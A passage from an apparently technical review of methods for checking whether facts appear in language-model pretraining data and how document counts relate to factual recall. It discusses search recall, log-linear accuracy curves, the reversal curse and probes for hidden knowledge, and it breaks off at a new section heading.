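A count of zero is good evidence that the corpus does not state the fact ten times, but it hardly changes the probability that the corpus states it once. Unfortunately, researchers are most likely to get a zero for facts that are rarely stated.

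The same formula gives an upper bound on the number of passages in the corpus. With a recall of 0.3, the search would miss all of nine passages only 4% of the time, so a count of zero rules out nine or more with 95% confidence. If the search covers only a fraction f of the corpus and has recall r, it finds each passage with probability f × r, and the bound is approximately 3/(fr). For a 1% sample and a recall of 0.3, the bound is about 1,000 passages.

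### When the misses are not independent

These formulas are too optimistic if the search tends to miss similar passages together. If five websites have copied one paragraph about Cecco, a query that misses the first copy will miss the other four. The probability of a zero is then 70%, the same as for one passage, rather than the 17% the formulas give.

Near-copies are common enough to matter. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequences that recur in the Pile and counted versions with up to four tokens replaced. For around 10% of the recurring sequences, these altered versions outnumbered the exact repetitions. The altered versions were also very unevenly distributed, so a reader can infer little about a particular passage from an average rate of duplication.

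A search can also miss passages by different authors for the same reason. For example, every page about a poet may use a spelling that the researcher did not think of. Suppose recall is 0.6 for half of all facts and zero for the other half, where the list of names is wrong. The average recall is still 0.3, but the probability of missing all five statements of a fact rises from 17% to about 51%. A count of zero then lowers an initial probability of 50% only to 34%.

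Searching again with different names, languages and methods helps more than running many similar queries. Counting copies of the same page as one passage also makes the bound more realistic.

### Measuring recall

A researcher can estimate r by running the search on facts already known to be in the corpus. The passages containing those facts have to be found without the search being tested, or its measured recall will automatically be 100%. One way is to draw documents from the corpus at random, write down a fact from each, and check whether the full procedure finds that document. The facts should be about as rare as those in the study, because a search that finds passages about Dante may miss passages about a lesser-known writer such as Cecco.

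Suppose the procedure finds 18 of 60 known passages. Its estimated recall is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 43%. The lower end is safer to use. At 20% recall, a count of zero rules out 14 or more passages, whereas at 30% it would rule out nine or more.

In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured what share of the relevant sentences BM25 finds. They ran 100 queries on a collection of 10,000 sentences that included all those labelled as stating the facts in question. On average, the first 25 results contained 52% of the labelled sentences, and 42% after a program had paraphrased the queries.

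A search avoids a false zero if it finds at least one correct sentence. The first result was correct for 83% of the original queries and 62% of the paraphrased ones, so at most 17% of the original queries and 38% of the paraphrased ones would have ended in a false zero. These figures are encouraging, but the rates could be higher in a pretraining corpus, where a correct sentence has to rank near the top among billions of documents.

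The judge's mistakes also reduce recall. In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected a sentence about the Premier of Taiwan because it did not connect the title with "President of the Executive Yuan", another name for the same office. In the Olmo 3 study, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which people had judged the test problem a special case of the training problem. If a search retrieves 60% of the true statements and the judge accepts 70% of those, overall recall is 42%.

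When no list of known passages exists, a second search can provide one. If an embedding search finds 50 passages that state the knowledge and a string search finds 20 of them, the string search has an estimated recall of 40%. This estimate is probably too high, because both methods tend to find the most plainly worded passages.

### Three verdicts

It is useful to report one of three verdicts for each fact. The examples below use invented results for Cecco's birthplace.

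The first is *found*, as in "At least three documents in the pretraining mix state that Cecco Angiolieri was born in Siena." The report should identify the documents so others can read them.

The second verdict is *not found by this search*, as in "No passage with 'Angiolieri' within 100 tokens of 'Siena' or 'Sienese' in the pretraining mix gives his birthplace. The search did not cover mid-training or post-training data." This verdict leaves open whether the fact is in the corpus, and it is the right one for most zeros, including those for the questions that Gu and colleagues labelled unsupported.

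The third verdict is *absent with a stated bound*, as in "With 95% confidence, at most 13 separate passages in the pretraining mix state his birthplace, assuming that the search finds each one independently with a probability of at least 20%." This verdict requires measuring the search's recall and searching every stage the claim covers. A bound of zero needs evidence from outside the search, for example that the event happened after the developers finished collecting the data, or that the researcher invented the fact. A bound above zero is useful only if a model is unlikely to learn the fact from that many passages.

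## How recall rises with the number of documents

A model is more likely to recall a fact when more of its training documents state it, but no fixed number of documents guarantees recall. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in documents adds about the same number of percentage points. A researcher who finds 5 or 5,000 documents stating a fact can use this pattern to judge whether the base model probably knew it before fine-tuning.

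### Counting documents for thousands of questions

Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker over 2.1 TB of text from five corpora to get document counts for two whole question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They stored the results as an inverted index of entities so they could quickly count the documents that mention any two entities together.

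They joined each question to all its accepted answers before linking entities, because the extra context made the linker more accurate. They then chose one pair of entities for each question. The answer entity was the one that occurred most often among the accepted answers, and the question entity was the entity in the question that shared the most documents with the answer entity. For the Dante question, the pair is Dante and Florence.

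The rule tends to produce high counts when a question names several entities. For the question "Which poet from Florence wrote the *Vita Nuova*?", Dante probably appears in more documents with Florence than with the book, so the rule would count pages about Dante and Florence, most of which never mention the *Vita Nuova*.

To check the counts, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one relevant document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained only part of the information needed. For example, one question asks which New York building by a certain architect was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. A page that says he designed the Chrysler Building but does not mention the brick would contain only part of that information.

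They add the two groups together and report a precision of about 60%. Under the stricter rule that a reader must be able to answer the question from the document alone, precision is 33% (95% confidence interval about 28 to 38%).

Low precision matters less here than it would in a study of a single fact. If only a third of the counted documents state the fact for every question, every count is three times too high. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts every point equally and leaves the slope unchanged. The slope would be wrong if precision differed between rare and common pairs, but Kandpal and colleagues do not break down the 300 judgements by count, so we can't tell whether it did.

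### The shape of the curve

In the main test, the prompt contained four example questions with answers, and a model's answer had to match an accepted one exactly. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. Kandpal and colleagues found similar trends for the GPT-Neo family and for Natural Questions.

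They grouped the questions into *log-spaced bins*, each covering a range ten times as wide as the one before: 1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Bins of equal width would work badly because the counts range from one to more than 100,000. If every bin covered 1,000 documents, a fact with 2 documents would be grouped with a fact with 900.

Each point on the curve is the average accuracy in one bin. Kandpal and colleagues left out bins with fewer than 500 questions, whose averages would be less precise. At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points in either direction with 500 questions, and about 14 with 50.

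The simplest way to describe the curve is with a straight line:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ n

Here n is the number of relevant documents and b is the gain in accuracy from having ten times as many. If BLOOM's accuracy is 25% at 10 documents and 55% at 10,000, then b is 10 percentage points and a is 15%. Doubling the number of documents adds 3 points, and multiplying it by five adds 7. This is why Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from collecting moderately larger datasets.

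A straight line eventually goes above 100%, so a logistic curve is a better choice for a fit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log₁₀ n

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The same two points give a = −1.53 and b = 0.43, so having ten times as many documents multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Between 10 and 10,000 documents, the two curves stay within about one percentage point of each other.

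The logistic curve is best fitted to the individual questions, with the bins used only for the graph. Bin averages hide differences within each bin, and an unweighted fit to them gives a bin of 500 questions the same weight as one of 5,000. Questions with no matches need a separate category because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every count makes the logarithm defined, but it treats a failed search as a measurement.

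Random errors in the document counts probably make the fitted slope somewhat shallower than the true one. They put some questions about rare facts in the high-count bins, which lowers the average there, and some questions about common facts in the low-count bins, which raises the average there.

### Fame and difficulty

A question's two entities may appear together in many documents only because the subject is famous. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the question entity and those that mention the answer entity. Across all questions, accuracy rose with each of these counts. But among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, neither single-entity count was related to accuracy. This makes sense, since a poet can appear on thousands of pages without any of them naming his birthplace. Gottesman and colleagues later found the same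 advantage for pair counts in Wikipedia.

People did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues measured this on questions that five people had answered, scoring each person against the other four. They suggest that rare facts lead to simpler questions, and that the Wikipedia articles about them are shorter and easier to read.

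However, these people had the relevant text in front of them. Their scores show that questions about rare facts are not harder to understand, but people would presumably also do worse on these questions if they had to answer from memory.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models the passage that contained the answer, the models behaved like the human readers. Their accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and was slightly lower for facts with more documents. Confusing wording or an awkward answer format is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores on rare facts without the passage.

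Difficulty can still distort comparisons between questions. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Improves During Pretraining?*. Instead of counting exact matches, they took eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year, and measured how much the predicted likelihood of a question and its answer varied among them. This variation is at best an indirect sign of how consistently the knowledge appears on the web.

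By the end of pretraining, six other models scored 7.3 points higher on the most variable questions than on the least variable ones, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. The gap fell to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for the average likelihood of each question and answer, a rough measure of difficulty, and to 1.4 when they also adjusted for how well the yearly models could distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. Studies of document counts would benefit from similar adjustments.

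### Retraining without the documents

The best way to rule out fame and difficulty as explanations is to ask the same questions of a model that never saw the relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each log-spaced bin, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on what was left.

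The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the difference was small on questions that had few. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop. This is good evidence that the deleted documents had helped the first model answer.

The retraining experiment does not show that recall depended on the sentences stating the facts. Removing Dante's birthplace this way would mean deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence, including most biographies of the poet. The retrained model might then fail because it had learned little about Dante in general. A more precise experiment would delete only the sentences that give his birthplace.

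The experiment also compares all the documents with none. It cannot measure how much accuracy a model would lose if a fact appeared in 1,000 documents instead of 10,000, so the evidence for the shape of the curve is still correlational.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but this does not separate the effect of the deletions from the effect of shorter training. Training a third model on a random 70% of C4 would have separated the two.

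The result for rare facts is hard to interpret because the first model already answered so few questions correctly. If it answered 5 of 100 correctly, its accuracy could fall by at most 5 points, which is close to the sampling error. The small difference therefore does not show that a handful of documents has no effect.

### The forecast for rare facts

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. However, the paper's introduction gives a figure of 10¹⁵ parameters for competitive accuracy on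 such questions.

The forecast is still an extrapolation, and nobody can test it directly, because a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would take up two million terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast extends the fitted line to a model nearly 6 million times the size of the largest. A close fit to a handful of models is weak evidence for a prediction so far outside their range.

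The forecast also assumes that only the size of the model changes. Developers have since changed their training data, as with Olmo 3, where the best pages were repeated several times. Kandpal and colleagues themselves suggested training for more passes over less text, or changing the training objective to favour important facts. If a new model does well on rare facts, its size may not be the reason, so its score can't be used to test the forecast. A better test would be to repeat the fit on a newer family of models all trained on the same public corpus.

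They considered larger models less promising than *retrieval*, in which a separate search supplies text along with the question. Adding the top three Wikipedia paragraphs from a BM25 search improved GPT-Neo's accuracy at every document count, with the largest gains for rare facts. However, retrieval does not help a study of fine-tuning establish what the model had learned in pretraining.

### When the pattern appears in training

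A count for the whole corpus includes documents that an early checkpoint has not yet reached. Biderman and colleagues therefore counted only the text that each Pythia checkpoint had been trained on. In the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on TriviaQA began to rise with the count after 65,000 steps, or about 136 billion tokens, 45% of the way through training. (They ran a similar test on arithmetic.)

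The smaller models mostly lacked the correlation, which Biderman and colleagues describe as an emergent property of larger models. A simpler explanation is that the smaller models, like the smallest nanochat models, answered too few questions correctly for any difference to show.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found the pattern at a similar stage in OLMo-7B. The study tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and compared recall with the number of documents containing both the subject and the object of each fact. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of this number was weak after 41 billion training tokens, but reached 0.95 after about 125 billion and was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. The similarity to Pythia may be a coincidence, since the models and questions differed.

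These counts come from the whole of Dolma 1.7, even for the early checkpoints. This matters little for common facts. If their documents are spread evenly through training, a checkpoint a tenth of the way through has been trained on about a tenth of the documents for each fact, and dividing every count by ten does not change a correlation with the logarithm of the count. But if only three documents state a fact, the checkpoint may have been trained on all of them or none, so for rare facts it is better to count batch by batch.

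The correlation of 0.93 is between the count and the probability of recall, which presumably means the share of facts recalled in groups with similar counts. It does not mean that the count can predict whether the model will recall a particular fact. To predict individual facts, the researchers found the cutoff in each language that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it did not.

| Language | Best cutoff (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Recalled facts below the cutoff |
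|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

For the English facts, the cutoff is barely more accurate than simply predicting that OLMo would recall every fact. That prediction would be right about 80% of the time, because OLMo recalled about 80% of the facts. Most of these facts are well known, and OLMo failed to recall about 200 that are above the cutoff.

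The best cutoff also varies from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so a threshold from one language should not be reused for another. The researchers argue that the model recalled facts below the cutoff mainly through transfer from English. As evidence, they show that its internal representations of questions about these facts were closer to those of the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong.

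Guessing may also have contributed. Many of the recalled facts were about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers, so a model can guess a country's continent correctly fairly often.

### Counts and the model's internal representations

Accuracy alone does not show how a model arrives at an answer. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked instead at the *vectors*, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the vector for Miles Davis at a middle layer of the model and o the final vector, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether a simple linear formula could replace the complicated calculation in between:

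o ≈ W s + b

The matrix W and the vector b have to be the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples of each relation. They used the formula to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would predict another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. The *causality score* is the share of such changes that work. Merullo and colleagues treated a relation with a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

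They applied this test to 24 relations in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints in training. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence. This required searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names, which took around a day on 900 processors.

The causality score correlated more strongly with the number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with the subject's count (0.66) or the object's (0.59). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, relations typically scored above 0.9 once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 4,000 in the smaller OLMo and about 2,000 in GPT-J, for which only counts for the whole corpus were available. In OLMo, whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made little difference.

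These thresholds are averages over whole relations, and a model can answer correctly without a linear representation, so they can't be used as the number of documents needed for recall. With five examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%.

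This example also shows that a fairly small model can recall some rare facts, so the forecast that rare facts require enormous models cannot hold for every kind of fact. Some star names, such as Alpha Centauri, indicate the constellation, which may make this relation easier to recall than expected from its document count.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict counts from the representations, which would be useful for models whose corpora are secret. A predictor built on OLMo estimated how often an object's name occurred in GPT-J's corpus to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 31% for always predicting the average. For pairs of names, the predictor was not reliably better than that baseline.

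The predictor's individual estimates could be very far off, so it cannot replace a search of the corpus. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus. The predictor estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but only 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

### Alternatives to the raw count

A raw co-occurrence count ignores how common each name is by itself. *Apple* appears in recipes and stories as well as business news, so many of its appearances have nothing to do with the company's headquarters. *NVIDIA* nearly always refers to the company. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) argues that a model should therefore learn the location of NVIDIA's headquarters more easily, even if both facts have the same co-occurrence count. It proposes a measure based on mutual information:

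I = P(s,o) · log( P(s,o) / (P(s) · P(o)) )

P(s) and P(o) are the shares of paragraphs that contain the subject and the object, and P(s,o) is the share that contains both. If the two names were unrelated, P(s,o) would equal P(s) · P(o), and the measure would be zero. (In information theory, mutual information is a sum of several such terms, and this is one of them.)

In an invented example, two companies each appear with their home city in one paragraph in a million. If the first company and its city occur together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and the second company and its city 10 times as often, the first pair has twice the score of the second.

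The researchers trained models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters on text they had collected, and added an existing model with 1.1 billion. They tested 12,468 facts, using 20 wordings of each question and 20 attempts at each wording. To make a version of the measure that adjusts for model size, they took the logarithm of I, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and raised the result to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters in billions.

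| Model size | R², raw count | R², mutual information | R², size-adjusted | Squared error, raw count | Squared error, size-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 0.709 | 0.806 | 0.859 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.680 | 0.775 | 0.841 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.855 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| 13 billion | 0.685 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.060 | 0.051 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the measure accounts for. The R² values are high partly because the researchers calculated them from the average accuracy of groups of facts with similar scores, which removes the differences within each group. They calculated the squared error from individual facts. Its square root, which gives a typical error, is 21 to 24 percentage points for the size-adjusted measure and 24 to 26 for the raw count, so even the size-adjusted measure gives only a rough prediction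 for a single fact.

Φ is constant within any one model, so the size adjustment only bends the curve. The higher R² for the smaller models shows that a curved relationship fits them better, but not that the formula captures the effect of size.

If the formula held across sizes, larger models would soon stop improving, because the power is already 1.08 at 13 billion parameters and cannot fall below 1. Kandpal and colleagues instead forecast that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. Four models with at most 13 billion parameters are not enough to show which is right.

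Some questions, such as "Who said 'I think, therefore I am'?", have no obvious pair of entities to count, so a researcher might count the n-grams in the question instead. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether the average count of a question's n-grams could predict hallucination in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama. They defined a *hallucination* as an answer that did not match the reference answer.

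They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The n-gram counts reached only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the probability the model gave its own answer predicted correctness better.

Combining the two helped a little. On TriviaQA, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On Natural Questions it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a plain cutoff on the model's probability alone reached 64.2%. Some of the improvement came from catching cases where the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer, which is a formatting error and not evidence of what the model knows.

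The weak result is unsurprising, because a phrase such as "in what city was the" is common whatever the question is about. Zhang and colleagues also found that 44.4% of the five-token sequences in the Natural Questions items did not occur in the corpus, excluding its books, so missing phrases are normal even for ordinary questions.

### Guessing the more frequent name

Accuracy can also rise with frequency because a model guesses names it has seen often. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model that always picks the more frequent name will often be right, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). But it will wrongly choose France over Brazil, because OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions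 France about three times as often, although Brazil is about 15 times its size.

To find out which strategy a model was using, Chan and colleagues predicted its choices, right or wrong, with a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln(c₁ / c₂) + d · ln(v₁ / v₂)

Here p is the probability that the model picks the first country, c₁ and c₂ are the number of times each name has appeared in training so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the true areas. The constant a captures a preference for whichever country comes first or last in the question. They then removed each term in turn to see how much worse the predictions became.

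In small models with 163 million parameters, the choices followed frequency at first and then position. The models learned to give the correct answer only if at least 0.1% of the training data was example comparisons. When Chan and colleagues made each country appear about equally often in the training data, the early reliance on frequency became much weaker, so the uneven frequencies had helped cause it.

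The same order of phases appeared in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing for certain tasks and sizes. Late in training, the small models still showed a trace of the frequency strategy, answering more accurately when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

A model is less likely to guess correctly on an open question than on a choice between two countries, but it can still guess Florence for a medieval Italian poet. Common answers tend to have high pair counts, so guessing them can make it look as if the model has learned more from more documents.

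One remedy is to include the separate counts in the regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log₁₀ n + c · log₁₀ nₛ + d · log₁₀ nₒ

Here p is again the probability of a correct answer, n is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the object, and nₛ and nₒ are the numbers that mention the subject and the object, respectively. If b is still clearly positive, accuracy rises with n even when nₛ and nₒ are held fixed.

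To check whether a model recalled an individual fact, a researcher can ask the same question about people for whom the common answer is wrong. If the model says Dante was born in Florence, but says the same of Petrarch, who was born in Arezzo, and Cecco Angiolieri, who was from Siena, its correct answer for Dante is poor evidence that it recalled his birthplace.

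## Facts that were in the corpus but are not recalled

A verified statement in the corpus shows only that a model had the chance to learn a fact. Suppose three pages of the training text say that Cecco Angiolieri was born in Siena, but the model answers Florence when asked where he was born. The model may never have encoded the fact. It may have encoded it but not expressed it, in which case a test of its internal states or a more helpful prompt could recover the correct answer. Or it may express the fact only in one form or direction, for instance when completing a sentence from one of the pages but not when answering a question.

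The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but fine-tuning could elicit the fact only in the last two.

### Knowledge tied to one wording

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in a controlled experiment that a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and other details. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

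When each person had only one biography, the models could recite the biographies but correctly answered fewer than 10% of the test questions. When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, the models correctly answered more than 95%.

A model trained on a biography with fixed wording may fail to recall the person's employer when asked, probably because it can predict the employer from all the preceding text without linking it to the person's name. A question supplies the name without the rest of the biography. If the wording and order vary during training, the name is the only reliable clue, so the model learns to use it.

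Forty copies of one page may therefore help a model less than five independent pages, which is another reason to report the number of distinct documents. The failure is probably less complete in models trained on real text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also helped the models answer questions about people with only one biography, and the web contains many such varied biographies.

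A model may also learn that two names appear together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence Is Not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on new facts and found that the models tended to learn only that the names appear together. The models could then answer simple questions but did poorly on questions that required reasoning with the facts. They learned the facts in a more usable form from text that implied them than from text that stated them outright.

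This is one reason a model might answer "Ravenna" to the Dante question. Dante appears with both Florence and Ravenna, and a model that has learned only these associations can't identify his birthplace. A simple test is to ask where he was born and where he died. A model that gives the same city both times has probably not learned the relation.

### Knowledge in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described another failure of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. They could answer when the statement was in the prompt. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the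 celebrity only 33% of the time.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often GPT-4's training text named the parent first. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, studied the effect of name order in OLMo 2 instead. They chose symmetric relations, such as marriage, and asked the model both "Is A married to B?" and "Is B married to A?" They tried up to 36 combinations of the two people's names and counted a fact as recognized if the model said yes to any of them.

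The name counts come from a proxy corpus, Dolma 1.7. Using a proxy should matter little here because the comparison is between names with over 100,000 occurrences and names with at most 1,000.

The 32-billion-parameter model recognized 70.9% of marriages between a frequent and a rare name when the question put the frequent name first, but only 45.0% when it put the rare name first. In a separate set of marriages that the source database lists with the rare name first, the figures were 66.4% and 42.1%, so the database's order does not explain the gap. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. The effect was smaller for siblings and mostly absent for places that share a border.

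The difference may come from a greater tendency to answer yes when a question begins with a famous name, rather than from knowledge. All the pairs were true, so this tendency would produce the same results. Asking about false pairs as well would show whether this is happening.

He and colleagues conjecture that famous people usually come first in sentences that also mention someone less famous, so the model is trained more often to predict the less famous name from the famous one than the reverse. A researcher could test this by searching the corpus for passages that mention both spouses and counting how often each name comes first.

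### Entities that appear once in the corpus

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge OLMo 2 encodes but does not express, using their LUMOS framework, which compares what a model saw in training with what it answers correctly. They identified people, places and other entities in passages from OLMo 2's web pages, Wikipedia text and scientific papers, then counted how often each entity's name occurs as an exact string in the pretraining mix. A language model wrote a four-option multiple-choice question from each selected passage.

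Ye and colleagues compared the most frequent entities with an equal number of entities whose names appear exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 86.5% of questions about the frequent entities and 53.6% of questions about the rare ones. The rare entities scored 84.3 on an internal test. They conclude that the model encodes rare facts but often fails to retrieve them, and that this gap narrows as models grow.

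The internal test was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. For each question, the researchers gave the model one right and one wrong answer and trained the probe to tell them apart using the vector at the last token. The 84.3 is the average probability, as a percentage, that the probe gave to the right answers. It is not the share of facts that the model encodes, and it can't be subtracted from an accuracy. Because it leaves out the probabilities given to wrong answers, a probe that gave every answer 84% would get almost the same result without being able to tell right from wrong.

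A second classifier allows a fairer comparison because it chooses among the same four options as the model. Ye and colleagues also applied both tests to questions about current events after 25 March 2025, which should be too recent for OLMo 2 to have seen.

| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities: model's accuracy | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Entities that appear once: model's accuracy | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
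| Entities that appear once: average probe score | 84.3 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| Entities that appear once: second classifier's accuracy | 75.7% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| Later events: model's accuracy | 47.5% | 52.6% | 60.5% |
| Later events: average probe score | 80.8 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| Later events: second classifier's accuracy | 67.1% | 74.8% | 75.0% |

The probe scores are about the same for events the model could not have seen. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the model stored a fact in training. It may instead reflect how plausible the right option looks beside the wrong ones. (On a second set of recent questions, from a news quiz, the scores were only 42 to 56, so they evidently depend on the kind of question.)

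The second classifier has the same problem. It beats the 7-billion-parameter model's own answers by 22 points on entities that appear once and by 20 points on later events. In the two larger models, the gap is wider for later events than for these entities. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because the model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random, while the classifier always picks the option it ranks highest.

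Even the model's 53.6% overstates what it recalls. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the facts and guesses at random on the rest has an accuracy of

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

so 53.6% corresponds to knowing about 38%. A model can often do better than random guessing by ruling out unlikely options, which may be how it reached 47.5% on the later events. If the two sets of questions were equally difficult, the single appearance in the corpus would be worth only about 6 points.

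The two sets come from different sources, so this estimate is rough. A better control would use the same method to write questions from pages that the developers collected but left out of the training mix.

The exposure counts are based on names, so they can misstate how often the corpus mentions a person or states a fact. A name that appears once may belong to someone the corpus mentions many times under another name. A fact about Dante counts as frequent because his name is frequent, even if only one page states that fact. The 33-point difference between the two groups is therefore a difference between well-known and obscure entities, and the number of passages stating each fact is unknown.

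### A test set built from failures

The main set of unseen questions in Ye and colleagues' analysis is different from the later events in the table. To build it, they made each recent question open-ended, put it to all three models 11 times, and discarded it if any model ever answered correctly. They wanted to remove questions the models could answer from older knowledge, but they acknowledge that this method favours questions the models fail.

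The filter exaggerates the importance of exposure. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on questions from its web and Wikipedia text and 43.8% on the filtered current-events questions, a gap of 36 points. It scored 60.5% on the unfiltered current-events questions, which reduces the gap to 20 points. The filter made little difference to the model's score on the news quiz.

The filter also affects a second finding, that models lose the ability to judge their own answers when the content is new. The largest model judged its answers correctly 84% of the time on questions from scientific papers it had trained on, but only 49 to 55% of the time on the filtered new questions, close to chance. On the unfiltered questions, its accuracy fell less, to 64 to 67%, and stayed above chance.

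The smallest model's judgements are misleading in a different way. It correctly judged whether its own answers were right only 28% of the time on the scientific questions and 61 to 66% of the time on the filtered new ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a model that called nearly all its answers incorrect would get similar figures, because about a quarter of its answers to the scientific questions and about two thirds of its answers to the new ones were wrong.

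### Ranking answers the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid some of these problems by comparing internal and external evidence on the same scale. They collect many possible answers to a question, score each one, and measure knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can come from the probabilities the model gives to tokens, which are external evidence, or from a probe of its internal vectors. If the probe produces a higher K than any external score, the researchers conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

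The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

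For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one, which suggests that repeated sampling can miss a fact the model has encoded. Some of these cases will be luck, since randomly ranking one right answer and 20 wrong ones would put the right one first about 5% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe which labels single statements as true or false may be detecting the model's uncertainty. For example, a model can be uncertain about Florence as the answer for Cecco without having stored the correct answer, Siena. Gekhman and colleagues instead rank every candidate answer to the same question, which is a stricter test and gives stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than LUMOS's average scores. But they did not search any training corpus, so their results do not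 show how often these facts appeared in the models' training data.

### Reproducing the original passage

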